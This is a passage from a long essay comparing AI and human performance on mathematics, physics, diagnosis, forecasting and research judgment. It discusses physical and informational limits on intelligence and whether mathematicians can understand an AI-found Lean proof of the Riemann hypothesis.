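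AI took 42 months to get from GPT-4's score on the school contest to the Navier–Stokes proof. That is far less than the four decades it took in chess, but it was not instant. Grace argued against the view that AI would cross the human range instantly, without spending years "being employable but cognitively limited", and that phrase describes the language models of 2023 to 2025 fairly well.

Machines have also passed the human range less completely than the famous results suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9 percent. No group of mathematicians has attempted the same list under the same conditions, so we can't convert this rate into a ratio of machine to human ability.

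Faster growth in computing power may explain part of the difference from chess. Vinding estimates that computing power grew a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, during the four decades of chess progress. A second post, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling. Twenty doublings would then account for 600 to 1,200 of the roughly 2,000 points between a novice and the champion, Garry Kasparov, and better software would have to account for the rest.

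Grace suspected that minds more like human ones might gain more from each doubling. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations. Its correlation with intelligence is about one third, which implies a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the same 2,000 points. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, or two doublings, so seven would take three and a half years.

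This equals 42 months only by coincidence, since chess ratings don't measure mathematical skill and Grace called each of the correlations problematic. But the calculation shows how two methods of building AI could cross the same range at very different speeds. Language models also started with a huge store of human work to learn from, an advantage chess programs lacked.

### Physics: nearly every calculation, a quarter of the projects

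Theoretical physics seems to have changed about as quickly. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that its research-level problems were "mostly unsolved" by the best models. Twenty months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research problems in Chandra and colleagues' test. The two tests use different problems, so their results don't measure progress on a single scale, but Chandra and colleagues think their problems are on average more advanced than those in earlier collections.

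The problems came from specialists, who were asked for unpublished ones whose answers nobody could guess or look up. One problem, about black holes, requires finding a paper on five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically, which took one of the paper's own authors about a day. The agents got a short statement of each problem, a web search tool and the ability to run programs, but no hints. Astra's whole run cost $116, or $2.33 per problem. Without web access it still solved 46, so it must have memorised much of the literature.

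Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors checked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra was right. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording. The score is somewhat uncertain because each agent took the test only once, and because some contributors had used AI to prepare their solutions, so those solutions might have leaked.

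The same model does much worse when it has to carry out a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on the physicist's own research. The agent gets a brief like one a professor might give a new team member, and must then read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, its numbers must be right and its paper must meet every criterion the physicist marked as essential. Astra passed 23 percent of its attempts, and the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27 percent.

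When the physicists examined the failed attempts of one version of Astra, they found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48 percent of them and poor physical intuition in 34 percent. Lack of knowledge was seldom the cause. In a typical failure, an agent made a wrong assumption and then tested its result with a method that relied on the same assumption, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. In other failures, the agent kept adjusting the wrong part of an experiment because it couldn't tell which source of error was important.

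Still, a pass rate of 27 percent doesn't mean that physicists are four times as good as the agents, because the contributors had spent about 270 days on each original project, while the agents had ten hours. The contributors were also certain to have a perfect record, because they submitted projects they had completed. Other physicists, given ten hours on a project outside their specialty, might have passed none.

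### Diagnosis, forecasting and research judgment

Medicine has one of the largest measured gaps. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both started with only part of the file and had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

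In forecasting, there is no clear gap between professionals and the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

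People were still better than AI at judging proposals for research on AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart, and the AI has to pick the one that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, agreed with the preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

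Some of the models' errors were crude. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. But the human standard is also uncertain, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering.

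A different way of measuring research judgment gives the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI development. The person or model under test designed the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model's lead is real but its size is uncertain.

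| Test | Best AI | People | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | 98% | Wrote the answer key | A number |
| Whole physics projects | 27% | Had completed the projects | Numbers and experts' criteria |
| Hard diagnoses | 83% | 36% | The known diagnosis |
| Emergency diagnoses | 80% | 47% | The known diagnosis |
| Forecasts | 0.26 points behind | Ten professionals | Later events |
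| Choosing between proposals | 60% | 77% | A researcher's opinion |
| Designing AI experiments | 2.3 times the human level | Best expert on each task | Experimental results |

### Why the gap is huge in some fields and absent in others

AI tends to do best where a computer can check the answer. A developer can let a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed. Nobody can do that with research proposals, because it may take years to find out which of two proposals was better. The same contrast appears within AI safety. In August, Anthropic described agents that search the literature, propose a way to correct a fault in a small model, train it for about half an hour and check on a benchmark whether the fault is gone. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But models were only slightly better than chance at choosing between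 research proposals in the same field.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science when they compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Chandra and colleagues have the same impression of physics, though they say they can't quantify it. Agents they asked for new problems seemed to dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting.

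Published tests probably overstate how far ahead machines are in general, because answers that are easy to check are also easy to score. But a checkable final answer doesn't guarantee that machines do well. The physics projects ended in numbers that a program could verify, yet Opus 5.5 got them right in only 46 percent of its attempts. The agents lacked a reliable way to check the steps in between, such as whether an assumption was sound. Forecasts are checkable too, but only weeks or months later, and a good forecast can still turn out wrong by chance.

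The size of a gap also depends on how much room the test leaves above the human score. Physicians who get 36 percent of hard cases right leave 64 points to gain, and MAI-DxO gained 47 of them. The physics tests use the experts' own work as the standard, so no machine can outscore them. A machine far better than any physicist would get 50 out of 50, one more than Astra. On TASTE, such a machine might lose marks, because the right answer is whatever a particular researcher preferred, and an AI with better judgment would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it scores AI proposals by how closely they resemble what researchers went on to publish. It finds them far behind on concrete approaches, and some of that shortfall could be originality. On TASTE, however, the order of two proposals affects the models' choices, which suggests that poor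 judgment is a likelier explanation for their low scores on that test.

Test conditions can affect a score as much as ability does. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out earlier this year. Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that by September, Astra had scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

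Comparing the machines with different people could reverse several of the results. The specialists who eventually solved the hard medical cases would score 100 percent on them, because their diagnoses are the answer key, and MAI-DxO would be 17 points behind. If You and colleagues had given random physicists ten hours per project, the agents would probably have come out ahead. In the calculation test, Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra is therefore far ahead of every individual on the whole set, but it is only faster and cheaper, not much more or less accurate, than the group of specialists who each contributed problems from their own field.

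No choice of mice would reverse the result of a contest between mice and people. A gap of that kind between machines and people is more likely in fields where choosing stronger human opponents makes no difference. Chess is one, because even the world champion loses to machines. Mathematics may be becoming another, since no group of specialists already had the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem.

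It is unclear whether forecasting bots will pull clearly ahead of professional forecasters. The bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap within a year, and if they were simply passing through the human range, they should soon have a clear lead. But the gap was already about as small in the spring of 2026 as in the summer. If it stays that small while models improve at everything else, the more likely explanation is that both teams are close to the best anyone can do on such questions.

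## What limits any intelligence, and how much room lies above people

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A person who notices this will call heads every time and be right on 60 percent of the tosses. A superintelligence with the same record of past tosses could do no better. The highest possible success rate depends on the information available. An observer with a camera that measured the coin's spin as it left the thumb might call nearly every toss correctly.

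People who expect AI to level off near human ability may therefore mean that minds can't get much better than ours, or that better minds would have little left to achieve. For example, if the near-tie between forecasting bots and professionals comes from a limit on prediction itself, we can't use it to judge how intelligent the bots could become.

### What computers can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. They also point out that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. The last column of the table shows whether each of the other advantages does.

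| Advantage | Direct effect | Is each system cleverer? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A model takes in several books in seconds | No, only faster |
| Faster processing | More steps of reasoning in the same time | Only against a deadline |
| Larger memory | More facts in view at once | Probably |
| Exact copying | One trained system becomes thousands | No, only more numerous |
| Shared learning | Copies pool their experience | Better informed, but no better at learning |
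| Movement between machines | The system can switch to a better computer | Only through the other advantages |

Processing speed is a borderline case, because it improves results only when time is limited. Genewein and colleagues add that more brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, and that most breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

Shared learning would mainly add knowledge. If a thousand copies of a medical system each saw 20 patients a day, every copy could have the lessons of 20,000 cases by evening. A doctor seeing 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, would need four years to see that many. But records of someone else's decisions can mislead a learner. If doctors chose a treatment for patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, a copy that learns from those records may wrongly conclude that the treatment made patients worse.

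Memory is the advantage most likely to make each system cleverer. A programmer who reads a long program page by page may never notice that two lines conflict, while a system that holds the whole program in memory could notice at once. People already have more working memory than chimpanzees, and machines could have more still. More capacity could also be a drawback. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines without this limit may not learn to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

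Most of these advantages therefore support Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence better than the quality form.

### Physical bounds on computation

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum, or 80 billion for each of its 86 billion neurons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and passes each signal to several thousand others. If we crudely count each signal passed on as one erased bit, the limit is tens of thousands of times higher than what the brain does. Present computers are also far from the limit. Genewein and colleagues concede that analog computation, which brains use, could in principle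 need less energy than digital computation.

The speed of light is a more practical constraint, because it limits how large a closely connected mind can be. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could pass a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Crossing a computer as wide as the Earth would take 42 milliseconds, and its distant parts would have to work more independently.

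Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on the information that fits in a given space are even further away, and none of these bounds suggests a ceiling near the human level.

### Experiments that run in real time

Faster thinking helps less when a project also has to wait for physical processes. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under seven hours, but the project would still take three months, making it only about four times as fast. Even faster thinking could save only the few hours still spent on thought.

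A better mind could shorten the wait for experimental results by running experiments in parallel or by replacing them with simulations. Simulations work only if they are precise enough, and Genewein and colleagues say they may not be for weather, living organisms, economies and societies.

A better mind could also choose more informative experiments, up to a point. Suppose a result has a million equally likely explanations, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500,000 experiments on average. An experimenter who always finds a test that splits the remaining explanations in half needs only 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. Nobody can reliably find the right explanation in 10, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities. Finding tests that split the explanations evenly may take great intelligence,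 but once someone has found them, more intelligence can't reduce the number of experiments further.

### Problems that are hard to compute

For some problems, the number of steps in every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through all its stops, and each additional stop doubles the work. If its computer can handle 50 stops, one a thousand times faster can handle 60, and one a billion times faster can handle 80. A reader of the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion argues that many economically important problems, such as planning and scheduling, are of this kind (computer scientists call them NP-hard), which would limit the value of superintelligence.

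But these limits apply to perfect solutions in the worst case, and the company needs only a good route through its actual stops. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and efficient methods can get as close to perfect as anyone likes. Another reader replied to the argument about NP-hard problems that people solve very large instances of 3-SAT every day. The task in 3-SAT is to find yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions. It is one of the hard problems in theory, but in practice the difficulty depends on which instances come up.

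Some of the limits are also only conjectures, because no one has proved that fast exact methods for these problems don't exist. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of 3-SAT take exponentially growing time. The limits from logic are proved, such as the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But people have no known way around that limit either, so it isn't evidence that they are close to the best possible mind.

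### Twenty more days of foresight

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. Suppose that forecast errors double every two days. If the initial error is e and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast lasts

t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides e by 1,000 and adds 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20, to the forecast. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. To add a whole year, the measurements would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times as precise, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A superintelligence could build better instruments and correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but it would gain only two days each time it halved the initial error.

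Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" of this sort and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The near-tie on Metaculus fits their prediction so far. The large gap in medical diagnosis fits less well with their broader claim that AI can far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks.

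An intelligence can sometimes control what it cannot predict. A pilot can keep a plane level through turbulence nobody could have forecast by correcting each deviation as it happens. A machine that reacted faster could do this better without predicting any further ahead.

### Facts that more data can't settle

Better measurement improves predictions of chaotic systems a little, but some uncertainty doesn't shrink however much data of the same kind we collect. Econometricians call this an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025) use it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* to question whether machines are on course to surpass people at making decisions with missing data.

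Their clearest example is a poll from May 2024. The response rate was below 1.4 percent, and 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, support in the whole population could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. That range is as wide as the share of people who didn't respond, so approaching a million more people wouldn't narrow it if they responded at the same rate.

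Narrowing the range requires a different kind of data or an assumption. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do, which gives a single figure of 54.4 percent. Dominitz and Manski don't find this credible. A weaker assumption is that support for Trump differs by at most five percentage points between the two groups. His overall support would then lie between 49.5 and 59.3 percent, so we still wouldn't know whether he had a majority. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Dominitz and Manski call the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

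Medicine has the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. An ideal randomised trial can still estimate the drug's average effect, because it makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. In real trials, some patients drop out or don't take the drug, and enlarging the trial doesn't recover the missing outcomes.

Dominitz and Manski think intelligence is largely the ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, without false certainty and without ignoring credible evidence. They see no sign that present machine learning will do this better than people, since its published methods mostly fill in missing data with artificial values and assume that the data are missing at random. They allow that a future kind of AI might find an approach that no person can now imagine.

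Dominitz and Manski's doubts about AI are less secure than their mathematics, which applies to any mind. An AI agent can read the econometric literature and use its weaker assumptions, whatever the usual practice in machine learning. It could also look for different data, for instance by following up people who ignored the poll, as they suggest. A superintelligence couldn't deduce an election result from a poll that nearly everyone ignored, but it might be much better than people at finding out what the poll missed.

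### Chollet's ball

The limits so far concern what intelligence can achieve, but François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, thinks intelligence itself also has a ceiling and that people are already near it. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in March 2026, in posts quoted by Noahpinion. He compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since a ball that is nearly round can be improved only marginally.

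The ratio comes from an earlier paper by Chollet. As Palermo (2021) explains, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the learner already knew and how much experience it had. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. This ratio must have an upper bound, because no learner can extract more information from its experience than the experience contains. The 20 experiments needed to choose among a million explanations are a small example of this limit.

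The existence of a bound doesn't show that people are near it. Chollet grants that smart individuals haven't quite reached it, but nobody has measured how far away they are. Replying to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell counts it as real evidence that people score about 85 percent on ARC and that AI systems scored much lower. But outscoring the machines of the time can't show how close people are to the best possible learner. AI has also improved quickly on such tests, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

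Chollet had made a different argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's claim that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck. Such a bottleneck could limit achievement even if human brains were far from optimal. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) answered that simulating even average people, faster and in larger numbers, would accelerate science. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky preferred to ask how a cognitive system's power grows with its resources. Both replies still apply to the newer argument, because a machine can run faster, in more copies and with more resources without learning more efficiently.

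Chollet accepts that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get these from external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help its owner think about more than about seven at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among a great many parts. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built. It also learned from a huge number of protein structures that biologists had already measured, so by Chollet's ratio it may be a poor learner. Yet no biologist could match its predictions unaided. So a machine can be far better than people at a task while being less intelligent in Chollet's sense, and a ceiling on his ratio would not prevent superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

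Smith takes the idea of a ceiling seriously. He had suggested a year earlier that people might be close to the theoretical maximum at some kinds of judgment, and observed that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart about where to have lunch. The difference may be due more to the task than to Tao, since there is only so much to get right in choosing a restaurant.

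But Smith also suggests in Noahpinion that the world may follow "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but which a machine could use. Language is the best example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it, with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone knowing quite how. Plasmas, turbulence and economies might have such regularities too. If so, Smith argues, even large groups of people couldn't find them, because each person can see only simple patterns and has to put them into words for the others. This is speculative, and some of these systems may be chaotic instead.

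Even when performance is already close to perfect, a small improvement can have large effects. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a person gets each step right 98 percent of the time. The person completes the plan 36 percent of the time, while a machine that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it 95 percent of the time. With 500 steps, the person succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts, and the machine succeeds 61 percent of the time. People can catch some of their mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller, but a small advantage at each step can still decide whether a long task succeeds, just as a small advantage in each game can decide a long chess match.

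### Could a superintelligence cure ageing?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the known limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The limits rule out some feats, such as sending a message faster than light. But most of the limits concern extremes or the hardest case of a general problem, and there may be an easy way to achieve a particular feat that they don't cover.

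General limits on computation and prediction are little help in judging whether ageing can be cured. No known law of physics forbids repairing an old body, and the energy needed to erase a bit is irrelevant. Finding the best combination of drugs for any possible organism may be too hard to compute, but doctors need only one combination that works well enough in people. Chaos may prevent anyone from predicting what each cell will do, but surgeons already set broken bones without such predictions. There may still be no cure, because it might require measurements that nobody can make in a living person, or so many separate repairs that each one causes new damage. Researchers would have to study the biology of ageing to find out.

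No amount of intelligence is likely to restore all lost biodiversity, because if an extinct species left no genetic material, the information needed to recreate it exactly is probably gone.

Even a superintelligence would need time to prove that a cure for ageing works. If it gave a 60-year-old a treatment meant to let people live to 150, it would have to wait 90 years to see the result. It could look for an earlier sign of success, such as a change in the blood, but it would have to assume that the sign predicts survival to 150. Nobody has lived that long, so there are no data to test that assumption.

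## Whether people could understand a superintelligence

A machine that found a cure for ageing would have to convince doctors that it worked, and the doctors might be unable to follow its reasoning. Some people expect that humans will never be able to understand such machines. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Vinding, was responding to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". If that idea is right, Vinge's prediction horizon is real and present knowledge won't help anyone predict what lies beyond it.

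"Incomprehensible" could mean that people can't predict what a machine will do next, can't predict what it will achieve, can't check its work, or can't understand why the work succeeds. A mind can fail in some of these ways and not in others. A goldfish can learn to expect food when someone walks up to the tank, so it can predict one result of human action, but it can't check or understand anything people do.

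### Losing to a chess engine

Suppose a club player rated 1,600 plays a chess engine rated 3,600. By the Elo formula, the player should expect to draw about one game in 50,000 and lose the rest. The formula may not be accurate for such a large gap, but the engine would almost certainly win any given game.

The player can know who will win without foreseeing any of the engine's moves. Predicting those moves is much harder. Even if the player guessed each move correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all 40 in a game would be about one in a trillion. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves, and so would be as strong as the engine.

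If a chess engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a player can check it by trying every reply. Understanding the reasons for a move may be harder. Programmers have computed perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. A program can confirm that each move is the best available, but strong players can't find a plan in most of the sequence. There may be no reason for a particular move except that every alternative takes longer.

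Results are easy to predict in chess because the rules never change and engines have a long record. Forecasters did much worse with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until AI helped to prove it in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts that just before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a resolution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Many of them don't update their numbers often, so they probably expected a resolution somewhat earlier than those dates. Claude, the model that helped to find the proof, did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent.

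### What people know and goldfish don't

Hanson argued that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether the first can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, but people can think abstractly and draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Hanson concluded that people can understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some far more capable than their own.

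The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, considered the extreme case of a Matrioshka brain, a computer that would surround a star and run on its energy. People can calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. They also know that signals between two such brains in different star systems would take years, which would limit how closely the two could work together. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside the brain would compete for its finite resources. Naam thought the real break in history came with symbolic language, and that people can now see further into the future than anyone could before symbolic language.

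Hanson and Naam show that the goldfish comparison is wrong, but the knowledge they describe is very general. The limit on a Matrioshka brain's computing is the same whatever the brain is thinking about. Economists can predict that a company will try to cut its costs, but not what it will invent. Someone who faced a superintelligence with only these theories would be much like the club player, who knows the rules and knows that the engine plays to win, but can't predict its next move.

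### Universal explainers and closed minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He compares minds to ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, while the ten ordinary digits are enough to write every whole number. A better notation might be shorter, but it couldn't express any more whole numbers. Deutsch thinks that minds became universal in a similar way once they could create explanations and criticise them. In his view, a superintelligence could think faster or remember more, but people can make up for that with computers. He regards the idea that some explanations would be beyond us even with that help as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

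The comparison with numbers also suggests an objection, because a system can be universal for one kind of thing and still leave others out. We can write any whole number with the ten digits, but no finite string of them gives the exact value of the square root of 2. We don't know whether human explanation also leaves some things out.

A different objection is that the universality argument leaves out limits on time and memory. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, including a chess engine. If the engine examines ten million positions in a second, a person examining one a minute would need about 19 years of nonstop work to do the same. At the end, the person would know the engine's move but might have no idea why it was good. Using a computer would avoid the delay but wouldn't explain the move.

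An explanation can also be too long for anyone to take in, even if every line of it is easy. No one could live long enough to finish one that takes 200 years to read. A group could divide it up, but then perhaps no member would understand the whole. Mathematicians came close to this before AI with the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred of them worked it out in more than 10,000 pages of journal articles, which hardly anyone has read in full.

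The philosopher Colin McGinn holds the opposite view from Deutsch. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that thing. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, and a person may understand things that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with people. He thinks consciousness has a perfectly natural explanation that humans can't reach.

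The disagreement between McGinn and Deutsch is hard to test, because a person who fails to understand something can't easily tell whether it is beyond human understanding or merely difficult. Powerful AI makes a partial test possible. If machines kept producing short explanations that they could all use but no person could ever learn, that would favour McGinn, whereas if people managed to learn each one after some effort, that would favour Deutsch.

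### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates the total with an error of only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error always stays small, growing roughly like the square root of the number being counted up to.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, without a readable paper. Computers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

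- The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several independent programs, written in different programming languages, accept every step.

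Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result therefore has to understand its short statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, but doesn't have to understand the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that don't rely on Claude's judgment, and anyone can run them again. Some AI results are quick to check too. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomials, on a Sunday in July, and others had verified the answer by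 the next morning.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered the objection about correctness a few hours later, but their certificate does not show whether anyone understands the proof.

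### What mathematicians understand so far

Alpöge understood part of the argument. He had found a simplified setting in which two very different ideas could work together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. The argument there relies on theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another kind. Claude suggested chaining them, using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum over a million numbers would take a thousand lifts. Alpöge saw at once how surprising this was. But he wrote that he intended to do his best "to understand and impart understanding" of the argument, so he evidently didn't yet understand all of it.

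His outline didn't help other experts much. One told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, that the outline read as if an insane person had written it and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some of the difficulty came from careless writing. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said his unpublished paper was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. He also bet that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted two much shorter Lean versions. The table shows how long each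 version would take to read at a minute per line and 2,000 hours a year.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | 142 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | Under 8 months |

A proof that was too long to read in a lifetime on Friday had been cut to a readable length by the following Wednesday. The compact edition proves the same five theorems, and it passed every check that *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes. So the length of a machine's first answer is poor evidence that people can't understand it. Someone could still read all 76,000 lines and miss the idea, since each step of Lean code has to pass a computer's check but the code doesn't have to make clear which steps matter.

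Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for people, with help from three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the two estimates from published theorems for suitably chosen primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also omits the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. Both works explain how the argument fits together, but for now they rely on the computer for its hardest part.

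Mathematicians want to know more about the proof. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Experts were quicker to understand the proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October. The hypothesis also limits the error in counting primes, but less tightly. Experts had worked through the argument by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), 13 days after the proof. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so experts already knew many of the pieces. Quanta Magazine presented this as an exception among recent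 AI proofs.

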